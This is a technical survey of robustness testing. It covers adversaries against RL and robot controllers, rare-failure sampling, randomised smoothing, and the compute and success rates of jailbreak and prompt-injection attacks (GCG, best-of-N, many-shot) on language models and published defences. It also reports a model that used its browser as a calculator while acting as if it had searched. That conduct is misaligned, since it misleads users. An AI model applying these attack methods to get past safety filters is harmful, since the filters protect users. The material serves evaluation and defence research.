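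If an evaluator can try only 20 of the 216 settings and picks them at random, the chance of including the one good setting for the direct method is about 9%. With PA-AD, the chance of at least one reward below 2,000 is about 99%. Trying all 216 settings of the direct method takes about 415 hours on the graphics processor that Sun and colleagues used, while a PA-AD search would need about five attempts on average, or seven hours.

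### Settings that work against one defence only

An evaluator has to search for adversary settings again for every defence, because settings tuned on an older defence can make a new one look more robust than it is. Andam and colleagues trained 432 PA-AD adversaries against each of six defences, one for every combination of settings, and listed the strongest 5%, or about 22 combinations, for each defence. They compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of combinations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of 22 that share four combinations have a similarity of 4/40, or 0.1. The similarities were low, which means that few of the strongest combinations for one defence were also among the strongest for another.

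For their main comparison, Andam and colleagues used 2,328 attackers per policy, made up of 1,296 PA-AD adversaries, 600 directly trained ones and 432 versions of Robust Sarsa. Earlier work typically used 30 to 200. Their training settings imply about 4.2 billion simulated steps for the attackers against one policy, roughly 2,000 times as many as the policy's own training. They also ran each attacker for 1,000 episodes. Evaluating six methods took about 8,292 CPU-hours per environment, or around 36 CPU-minutes per attacker.

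Andam and colleagues reduced the work of choosing training settings for each defence by first testing candidate policies against only 20 randomly chosen adversaries, then testing the survivors against the full set. Random search might save more computation. Against one defence, they compared the full grid of settings for Robust Sarsa with random samples of 7, 14, 28 and 56 settings. No sample produced a stronger attack than the full grid, but the larger samples came closer.

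### The worst attacker and the worst few per cent

With thousands of attackers, the evaluator also has to decide how to summarize the results. Andam and colleagues argue against the mean and the median. In their example of five policies, both measures give the top rank to a policy that a few attackers reduce to very low rewards. Another policy has no such failures but ranks lower because its typical reward is lower.

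They recommend reporting the lowest reward together with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average reward over the fraction α of attackers that produce the lowest rewards. With 100 attackers and α = 0.05, CVaR is the mean of the five lowest rewards. A small α suits applications where even a rare failure is unacceptable, and a larger α gives more weight to ordinary attackers.

The choice of α can change which defence ranks higher. On Walker2d, the lowest reward was 2,155 for Advis, the defence that Andam and colleagues propose, and 401 for SA-Reg, which uses the same penalty as SA-PPO. Advis was also better for α up to 0.02, but SA-Reg was better from there to 0.1, the highest value they tested.

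CVaR is less sensitive than the minimum to one lucky attacker, but it depends on which attacker settings the evaluator included. With 400 attackers, CVaR at α = 0.05 is the average of the 20 lowest rewards. If the evaluator adds 400 useless attackers, it becomes the average of the 40 lowest and rises, although the policy is the same. Adding attackers can never raise the minimum. CVaR is also at least as high as the minimum, so it is a looser upper bound on the worst-case reward. Two laboratories can compare their CVaR figures only if they use the same set of attackers.

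### Game opponents and four-legged robots

An adversary can alter observations or actions, but it can also be an opponent whose moves change the environment. If the tested policy is fixed, finding the best opponent again means solving a Markov decision process. Researchers have used this approach to train opponents that beat superhuman Go programs.

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained adversaries against two neural controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The adversaries could combine pushes, errors in the robot's estimate of its orientation, and misleading steering commands, each kept within realistic limits based on experience from field robotics. The researchers left out joint sensor errors because these are negligible in modern robots.

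The adversary receives a penalty for every step in which the robot doesn't fail, and smaller rewards for tilting the robot, shaking it or overloading its joints. Without these smaller rewards, the adversary would have little to learn from until the robot first fell. Its reward is not simply the controller's reward reversed, because most of the controller's reward depends on how accurately the robot follows speed commands, and a robot can follow them badly without falling.

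Adversaries trained this way tend to switch back and forth between the largest allowed values, which real sensor errors don't do. Shi and colleagues penalized the size of the adversary's network weights, which limits how sharply its output can change. The resulting attacks were smoother but still made the controller fail in simulation.

The first controller was a small network that walks without seeing the terrain. The adversary could push the robot's body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, which is about a fifth of the weight of a 50-kilogram robot. Shi and colleagues commanded the robot to walk forward on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second and at first let the adversary push sideways in only one direction. The adversary learned to make the robot fall. They then trained the controller further against these pushes and let a new adversary push from both sides. It made the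 robot fall again, mainly by pushing from the side the first adversary couldn't use. Shi and colleagues had left that gap on purpose, so the experiment confirms that the method can find a known weakness. The result also means that an evaluator has to train a new adversary after every repair, because the old one can only show that the old attack no longer works.

For comparison, Shi and colleagues ran four standard push tests. One applied a constant force, two changed the push every two seconds, and the last applied a single impact. The direction or the force was random in each test, whereas the trained adversary could adjust its push at every control step based on the robot's motion.

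The second controller was much stronger. A team had used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition, and it also uses terrain measurements. The adversary could give speed commands of up to 0.5 metres per second in either direction along each axis. A sequence of small attacks of different kinds destabilized this controller even on flat ground. Shi and colleagues repeated attacks on the real robot, but without the pushes, because they could control those forces only in simulation.

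## Estimating rare failures by sampling

A trained adversary can show that some sequence of pushes makes a robot fall, but not how often the robot will fall in ordinary use. Attacks and deterministic certificates address whether any allowed input causes a failure. Sampling estimates the probability of failure under a stated distribution of inputs, such as the gusts recorded at an airfield or the prompts that users typed last month. The estimate applies only to that distribution.

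### The rule of three

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, and N independent trials all pass. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so

p ≈ 3/N.

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million trials, an evaluator needs about 3 million trials without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million trials.

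Measuring a failure rate takes more trials than bounding it. For N trials and a failure rate of p, the relative standard error of a simple count is about 1/√(Np), so 10% precision takes 100/p trials, or 100 million for a one-in-a-million failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives 10 million samples for a language model that fails once in 100,000 prompts. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) gives the same number for a failure rate of one in 1,000, because its target is 1% precision.

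Random testing can miss a single bad input even with the largest feasible number of tests. Suppose that exactly one image within 8 colour levels of a small photograph fools a classifier. The photograph has 3,072 colour values with 17 options for each, so the region holds about 10^3780 images, and a random search is almost certain to miss the bad one. The rule of three still gives a correct bound on the failure rate under random sampling, but an adversary who can compute the bad image can fool the classifier every time.

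### Importance sampling and splitting

Importance sampling draws inputs from a proposal distribution Q, under which failures are common, and corrects for the change. Let P be the distribution of interest. Each failure x counts as

weight = P(x)/Q(x),

each success counts as zero, and the average over all runs estimates the failure probability under P. The estimate is unbiased as long as Q can produce every failure that P can.

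Suppose gust strength follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a drone crashes if a gust exceeds 4. The crash probability is about 32 in a million, so plain sampling needs about 3.2 million simulated gusts to estimate it with 10% precision. If the evaluator shifts the mean to 4, half of the sampled gusts cause a crash. A gust of strength x then has weight e^(8 − 4x), so a crash at 4.1 counts as 0.00022 and one at 5 as 0.000006. Averaging these values over all runs, with runs that don't crash counted as 0, gives the same precision after about 450 runs.

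If the drone also crashes in gusts below −4, from the opposite direction, the true probability doubles to 63 in a million. The shifted distribution produces such a gust about six times in 10^16 runs, so in practice the estimate stays at 32 in a million. The estimate is still unbiased in theory, because one of those gusts would have a weight of at least 26 billion. The standard error does not reflect the missed crashes, because the evaluator calculates it only from the runs that happened. Drawing a tenth of the gusts from the original distribution limits every weight to 10, but is no more likely to find the second kind of crash than plain sampling with a tenth as many runs.

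Splitting doesn't require a guess about where the failures are. The evaluator scores each run, for instance by the drone's smallest distance from an obstacle, and keeps the worst tenth. The program then makes slightly altered copies of those runs, discards any copy that scores better than the cut-off, and repeats the process with a stricter cut-off. The failure probability is a product:

P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(failure | last level).

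If a tenth of the runs pass each of six levels, the estimated failure probability is 0.1^6, or one in a million. With 1,000 runs per level, the estimate takes about 6,000 runs. Its relative standard error would be about 23% if the runs were independent, but the real error is larger because the copies resemble each other. Plain sampling would need about 18 million runs for a 23% error. Splitting can also miss a failure that the score doesn't reflect, such as a software fault at one particular speed, because runs close to that fault may look safe and be discarded.

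### Automated vehicles

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha et al., 2018) applied importance sampling to simulated cars on a 2-kilometre stretch of a California highway. Models of human drivers, trained on recorded traffic, controlled five other vehicles. Each run sampled those vehicles' starting positions, angles and speeds, and 404 network weights that determined how they drove. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold.

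One study used the cross-entropy method to find its proposal distribution. The method runs a batch of simulations, picks out the most dangerous 1%, shifts the sampling distribution towards them and repeats. Under the resulting distribution, other vehicles boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove 20% faster. This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling.

To check the estimates for one of their two controllers, they ran 1.3 million plain simulations. The table gives dangerous runs per million, with standard errors:

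| Threshold | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Importance sampling, 100,000 runs | Plain, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14.1 |
| 0.15 | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66.1 ± 15 | 100 ± 31.6 |
| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

The number of runs needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard error, so importance sampling needed about a quarter as many runs as plain sampling at 0.15 and no fewer at 0.20. These figures exclude the search for the proposal, which took 100 batches of 5,000 runs, five times as many runs as the estimate. The gains are much smaller than in the one-gust example, partly because each run's weight is a product of factors for about 500 random quantities and can become numerically unstable. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore kept the proposal close to the original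 distribution.

At three of the four thresholds, importance sampling gave a lower estimate than the 1.3 million plain runs, and at the 0.19 threshold the gap was about 2.5 standard errors. The differences may be due to chance, or the proposal distribution may have rarely produced some kinds of dangerous run. Its starting conditions had only half the variance of the original ones. All the estimates depend on how well the driver models represent real traffic, which more simulation can't improve.

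### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can't certify an ordinary classifier, because it can miss a single misclassified image. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by changing the classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the original network is most likely to choose when normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is added to every colour value. A single misclassified image has almost no effect on how likely the network is to choose each class under this noise.

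Let p be the probability that the network picks the top class when the noise is centred on the original image. An adversary who moves the image by an ℓ2 distance r also moves the centre of the noise. The vote falls furthest if the network's decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the move, and even then the top class keeps a probability of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above one half, so the class still wins, whenever

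r < σΦ⁻¹(p).

No allowed change within that radius can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. If p is 0.9, the radius is 1.28σ.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the evaluator estimates it. In the standard procedure, which *Robust and Accurate* (2022) describes, a first set of noisy copies identifies the likely top class. A second, larger set then gives a lower confidence bound on its probability, and that bound takes the place of p in the formula. If all n copies in the second set agree, the bound at an error rate of 0.001 is 0.001^(1/n), or roughly 1 − 6.9/n. This is the rule of three with 6.9 instead of 3, because the required confidence is 99.9%. It limits the radius even for a network that never changes its answer under noise:

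| Unanimous samples | Lower bound on p | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) reports that certifying a useful radius typically takes 100,000 samples or more per image. Certifying 10,000 test images at that rate takes a billion forward passes, compared with about 72 million for AutoAttack on the top CIFAR-10 model. Each certificate also has a probability of up to 0.001 of being wrong, so 10,000 certificates would include up to ten false ones on average.

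Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box and works on large ones. In Li, Xie and Li's 2020 survey, *SoK*, it was the only approach that scaled to full-size ImageNet. But the certificate covers only the smoothed network, so users have to run that version, which needs many passes through the original network for every prediction.

The certificate is also much weaker under the ℓ∞ norm. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 values of a small image by 8/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. Even if all 100,000 samples agree, certifying that distance requires a σ of at least 0.46. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, σ would have to be about 3.2, which is enough noise to obscure the image.

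### Certifying with fewer samples

Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, found that using 10 to 100 times fewer samples commonly reduces the robustness radius by only about 20%. The loss depends on how consistently the model classifies noisy copies of the input. Going from 100,000 samples to 1,000 reduces the radius by 35% if every copy is assigned the same class, but by only about 12% if 90% of them are assigned the top class.

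The sample count can also vary between images. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) sets the count separately for each input, which makes certification on ImageNet more than four times as fast while limiting the reduction in certified radius to 0.10.

An evaluator who needs to certify only a fixed radius needs even fewer samples. Certifying a radius of σ requires a lower bound on p above 0.841, and 40 unanimous samples are enough. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) samples in stages, stops once an image is certified or seems unlikely to be, and moves on to a much larger batch only if the result is unclear. An evaluator can't check the usual bound after every sample and stop once it is high enough, because each check is another chance of error. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for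 Adversarial Robustness* (2024) solves this with confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at all sample counts simultaneously.

### Rare outputs of language models

A language model usually picks its words at random from a probability distribution, so it can refuse the same prompt a thousand times and then give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it instead generated 10,000 random responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

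That test takes over 3 million responses per model. Angell and colleagues reduced the number with importance sampling. As the proposal distribution, they used the same model with a vector added to its internal activations to make it less likely to refuse. Each response is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. To keep the weights moderate, the altered model can generate just the first few words and the original model the rest, since words generated by the original don't change the weight.

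The method matched the estimates from 10,000 plain samples with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But the comparison left out requests for which the plain samples contained no harmful answer. By the rule of three, those requests could have had any probability up to about 3 in 10,000, so the comparison is little evidence that the method's smallest estimates, some of which were below one in a billion, are accurate. Small changes in wording can also change the estimate greatly. For the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million for one request and 19% for a paraphrase of it.

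This method needs access to the model's weights and a proposal that fails in the same ways as the original model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead use a form of splitting in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They sample only from the original model and move the sampling budget towards unfinished responses that look more likely to end in the rare event.

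*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to prompts. The method converts random numbers into strings of word pieces and searches for prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. The estimated probabilities of such answers varied substantially with the model used to convert the numbers into text, so the paper presents them as a way to compare models on a common set of prompts, not as failure rates for real use.

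### Forecasting from a small test to deployment

A developer may test a model on 1,000 prompts and then deploy it to answer billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the most dangerous prompts in the test. Each prompt gets the score −ln(−ln q), where q is the probability of the unwanted output. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls nearly linearly as that score rises, once the score is high enough. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to higher scores.

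Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a failure probability q of at least e^−16, about one in 9 million, and one in 1,000 has a q of at least e^−8, about one in 3,000. If the exponent keeps halving with every tenfold increase in prompts, the forecast q for the worst of 10,000 prompts is e^−4, or 1.8%, and for the worst of 100,000 it is e^−2, or 13.5%. A test that drew one response to each of 1,000 prompts would probably have produced no failures.

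Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly used the probability that the model would output one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single forward pass to compute. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. If the average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

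They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output among up to 500,000 prompts with one response each. Forecasts based on 1,000 prompts had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they measured how often responses contained a telltale keyword, which required at least a million responses. The average error in the worst prompt's probability in that test was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5.

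The test prompts and the simulated deployment prompts came from the same source in all these experiments. Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case accurately for held-out prompts, but they split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests at random, so nearly every request had paraphrases in both the held-out set and the set used to make the forecast.

The straight-line forecast is less reliable on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried it on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They scored each prompt by the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below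 the highest probability among 2,050 others.

The forecast error can be divided into three parts. Random variation in the top scores tends to push the forecast up. Fitting a straight line to a curved tail can make the forecast too high or too low. The third part arises when a dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in deployment, which always makes the forecast too low. The same problem occurs when a proposal distribution misses a failure mode, and no formula can correct the error if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones.

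Schwarzer and Niekum suggest instead fine-tuning the model until its tail is easier to extrapolate. In a game where models had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the WildChat prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced it by a factor of 3.2. The training needs examples of the rare prompts, so it can't prepare a model for a kind of prompt that nobody has thought of.

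A developer with real traffic can sample from it directly. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had an unreleased model write a new one. They estimated the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 this way and compared them with the rates after release. Across several GPT-5 models, the median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for cases where the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2.

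Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the live product. Williams and colleagues calculate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half.

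This method doesn't extrapolate, so like any plain sample, it can't measure behaviour too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

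## Measuring attack effort against language models

Forecasts based on sampled prompts don't account for people who deliberately search for wording that makes a model misbehave. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safety training. A prompt injection places harmful instructions in something the model reads for its user, such as an email or a web page. For both attacks, the inner maximum is taken over texts, and each search step takes more computation than it does for images.

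### Why text is harder to search

An image attack can follow the gradient by changing colour values slightly, but text can't be changed in small steps because each token is a distinct word piece. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible strings of 20 tokens. A gradient can suggest which tokens to replace, but only by treating them as if they could change gradually, so the attack still has to run the model on each candidate. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that the widely used attack Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to optimize 20 tokens. That is 256,000 queries for one text, compared with AutoAttack's average of up to 7,566 per image. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable.

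Checking a candidate also takes longer for a language model than for a classifier. A single forward pass shows whether a classifier's label has changed, but a language model has to generate an answer of perhaps a few hundred tokens. Evaluators then usually use another language model, the judge, to decide whether the answer is harmful.

The judge's errors add up over repeated attempts. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a test with 10,000 attempts per request will produce about ten false alarms per request, and almost every request will count as a success. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, therefore reviewed every flagged answer by hand. But their program stopped attacking a request once the judge flagged an answer, so a false alarm could end a search that might have succeeded later. For some models this made the success rate level off too early.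 A search that maximizes the judge's score may also find prompts that exploit the judge's errors instead of prompts that make the tested model give harmful answers, and a judge much weaker than the tested model may fail to detect harmful content in a disguised answer.

### What one attempt costs

Besides the template attack and the gradient attack (a version of GCG), Ehghaghi and colleagues tested an attacker-model attack, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt after each refusal. With model sizes in parameters and text lengths in tokens, one attempt costs:

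template = 2 × target × answer + 2 × judge × judge's text

attacker model = template + 2 × attacker × attacker's text

gradient = template + 131 × 2 × target × prompt

The 131 covers the 128 candidates per step and a gradient that counts as three forward passes.

For a target with 7 billion parameters, a prompt of 100 tokens and an answer of 250, generating the answer takes 3.5 trillion floating-point operations (TFLOPs), and computing the gradient and evaluating the candidates takes 183 TFLOPs. A judge with 8 billion parameters that reads 2,000 tokens, about the length Ehghaghi and colleagues give, takes 32 TFLOPs. A gradient attempt therefore takes about six times as much compute as a template attempt with the judge included, and 53 times as much without it. An attacker with one request can read the answers instead of using a judge, but an evaluator with thousands of answers usually can't.

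The published compute totals are inconsistent with the judge processing texts of that length. Against the smallest model, the template attack reached a 50% success rate with an average of 8.2 TFLOPs per request, a quarter of what a single judge call would take at that length. Either the judge processed much shorter texts or the totals omit some of the judge's compute, so the compute ratios between attacks are less certain than their narrow confidence intervals suggest.

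### The risk–compute curve

The study's main tool is a curve that plots the share of requests broken so far against the average computation spent per request. Suppose each attempt takes 10 TFLOPs and the evaluator attacks 100 requests. If 30 attacks succeed on the first attempt, the curve starts at 10 TFLOPs and 30%. Only the other 70 requests need a second attempt, which raises the average across all 100 to 17 TFLOPs. If 20 of those succeed, the compute to 50% risk is 17 TFLOPs. The computation per successful attack is twice that, because it includes the computation spent on the half of the requests that were not broken.

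These are the results on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with at most ten attempts per request:

| Target | Template: TFLOPs to 50% (success after ten) | Attacker model | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8.2 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 20.0 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.4 (98%) | 33.9 (97%) | 173.7 (81%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.8 (94%) | 38.9 (97%) | 399.7 (73%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.2 (86%) | 31.3 (98%) | not reached (36%) |
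| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 24.5 (83%) | 44.8 (75%) | 189.0 (67%) |
| Tulu3-8B, early safety training | 52.4 (50%) | not reached (42%) | not reached (31%) |
| Tulu3-8B, final version | 25.7 (90%) | 72.4 (79%) | 503.6 (54%) |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the gradient attack took about 400 TFLOPs to reach a 50% success rate, while the template attack took about 23 and the attacker model about 39. The two attacks that used less compute also eventually succeeded on more requests.

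The gradient attack needed 20 times as much computation against the largest Qwen2.5 model as against the smallest. Most of that increase comes from running a model 15 times larger, but the attack's lower success rate shows that the larger model is also somewhat more resistant. The computation needed for the template attack rose only 2.8-fold.

Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, was harder to break than the original with the attacker model but much easier with the gradient attack, GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because the extra training used natural-sounding prompts, which look nothing like the strings GCG finds. For the safety-trained model, the compute needed to reach 50% risk under the template attack varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, so the average can hide a category that takes little effort to attack.

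An attacker can avoid computing gradients through a large target model by optimizing prompts on a smaller model and reusing them on the target. These prompts succeeded on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B, and more optimization didn't help much. The paper identifies the smaller model as Qwen2.5-0.5B in its results but as an 8-billion-parameter model in its description of the set-up, which would require about 16 times as much compute per optimization step.

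One run covers 200 requests with one random seed. It took 0.5 to 1 GPU-hour with the two faster attacks and 3 to 10 with the gradient attack, so ten seeds of the gradient attack take up to 100 GPU-hours per model. This is still a light test, because the gradient attack tries only 1,280 candidate prompts (ten steps of 128), 200 times fewer than GCG's usual 256,000. At the same rate, a full-length run would take roughly 600 to 2,000 GPU-hours. "Not reached" in the table means only that ten steps weren't enough, and the gradient attack may look weak partly because it stopped early.

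Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that all their targets had 8 billion parameters or fewer, that a single automated judge determined whether each attack succeeded, and that no attack was designed against a particular defence. The figures are useful for comparing these attacks on these models, but they don't measure the effort needed to break a current commercial system.

### How success grows with attempts

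The simplest way to increase attack effort is to keep trying. Hughes and colleagues sent randomly altered copies of each of 159 harmful requests to models from 2024 until one copy worked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once without changes. With 100 altered copies per request, the success rate was 41%, and with 10,000 it was 78%. A test of GPT-4o with 100 copies per request reached 50% and cost $9. A successful prompt worked again only about 20% of the time.

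They found that the success rate after N attempts roughly followed a power law:

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b).

A curve through the two Claude figures gives b ≈ 0.28, which implies a success rate of about 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000. When Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to 1,000 text attempts and used it to forecast the success rate at 10,000, the average error was 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final attack success rates.

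*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why a power law appears. For any one request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but averaging over easy and hard requests produces a slower curve. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success on half the requests and a 0.1% chance on the other half. After 100 attempts, the attack has broken nearly all the easy requests and about a tenth of the hard ones, or 55% in total. After 1,000 attempts, the total is 82%, and almost all of the increase comes from the hard requests.

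In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) model the spread of p with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under this model, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where α describes how many requests have a p close to zero. If 100 attempts leave 40% of requests unbroken and α is 0.3, 1,000 attempts will leave 40% × 10^(−0.3), or about 20%. When they used 100 attempts to forecast the result of 1,000, their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

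A test that allows only a few attempts can rank attacks in the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random alteration did worse than a more sophisticated attack after one attempt but better after fifteen.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. It models p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, as roughly log-normal across requests, with fewer extremely hard requests than a beta distribution would give. The exponent then grows with the number of attempts, so a power law fitted to a short test underestimates the success of a long one. This agrees with the low forecasts that Hughes and colleagues reported. But if 100 attempts at a request all fail, p could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three, so a short test can't easily distinguish between the two distributions.

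Biroli's five-parameter model predicted the results for 10,000 altered copies of a request from 100 copies. However, most of the results come from sampling 300 answers to each of the 100 copies, or 30,000 answers per request, which is three times as many as testing 10,000 copies directly needed. The experiments used open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and mostly added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outside attacker can't do.

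Attempts also vary in how much computation they take. Hughes and colleagues combined their method with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of bad behaviour. This reduced the number of attempts needed for a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 274. But each of those prompts is much longer, so the number of operations fell by a smaller factor than the number of attempts.

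### Attacker compute, model size and reasoning time

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how attack success changes when the attacker or the defender uses more compute. They mostly tested language models turned into classifiers, such as spam filters, because the label shows whether an attack succeeded without the need for a judge. The models ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters.

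Size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. On film reviews, the gradient attack fooled the smallest model in one family almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. More attack computation raised the success rate smoothly for every model. Larger models always took more operations to attack, because each query to them takes more computation.

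Before adversarial training, an attack on the spam task that used a millionth of the model's original training computation succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the original training computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. But if the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate with less than double the attack computation. This advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage, though this extrapolates from classifiers with fewer than 12 billion parameters.

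The protection also depended on where the attacker could add text. Models trained against text added at the end of a prompt didn't reliably resist text added at the start. Testing the start of the prompt takes much more computation, because the model can't reuse its stored calculations for the words that follow. Howe and colleagues ran that test with only one random seed.

An evaluator also has to choose how long the model reasons. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) finds that many attacks on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini succeeded less often when the models reasoned for longer, in some cases almost never, though there were important exceptions. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra computation helps most when a model is already fairly robust.

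Longer reasoning also increases the computation needed to test a model. A model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before a 250-token answer uses about 41 times as much computation per attempt as one that answers directly. An evaluator with a fixed amount of computation can therefore make only about a fortieth as many attempts, so the attack success rate will fall even if the reasoning does not improve robustness.

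### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences without a tight limit on effort. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence they picked the method they thought most likely to work. One method used reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker, another had a language model mutate the most promising prompts, and a third used gradients.

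| Defence | How it works | Success of the automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Added prompt text | over 95% |
| RPO | Optimized prompt text | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter | over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| MELON | Hidden check | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |
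| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | bypassed in every case |

The old and new results differ mostly because the new evaluations put more effort into the attacks. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% success rate for a fixed set of attacks, and the adaptive search reached 96% in the same setting. As with image classifiers, the original tests had replayed old attacks or run general-purpose ones with little computation.

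More attempts don't fully make up for using a simple attack instead of a trained attacker. Hughes and colleagues needed 10,000 altered copies of each request to reach a 52% success rate against Circuit Breakers, while the trained attacker reached 100%. Both tests used HarmBench requests, but the specific requests and the standard of success may have differed.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 people. The participants together broke every case in a selected subset, while the automated search broke 69% of them. An evaluator who relied on the search alone would therefore have counted almost a third of those cases as safe. The result doesn't show that a typical expert would beat the search, because it compares a whole crowd with one program.

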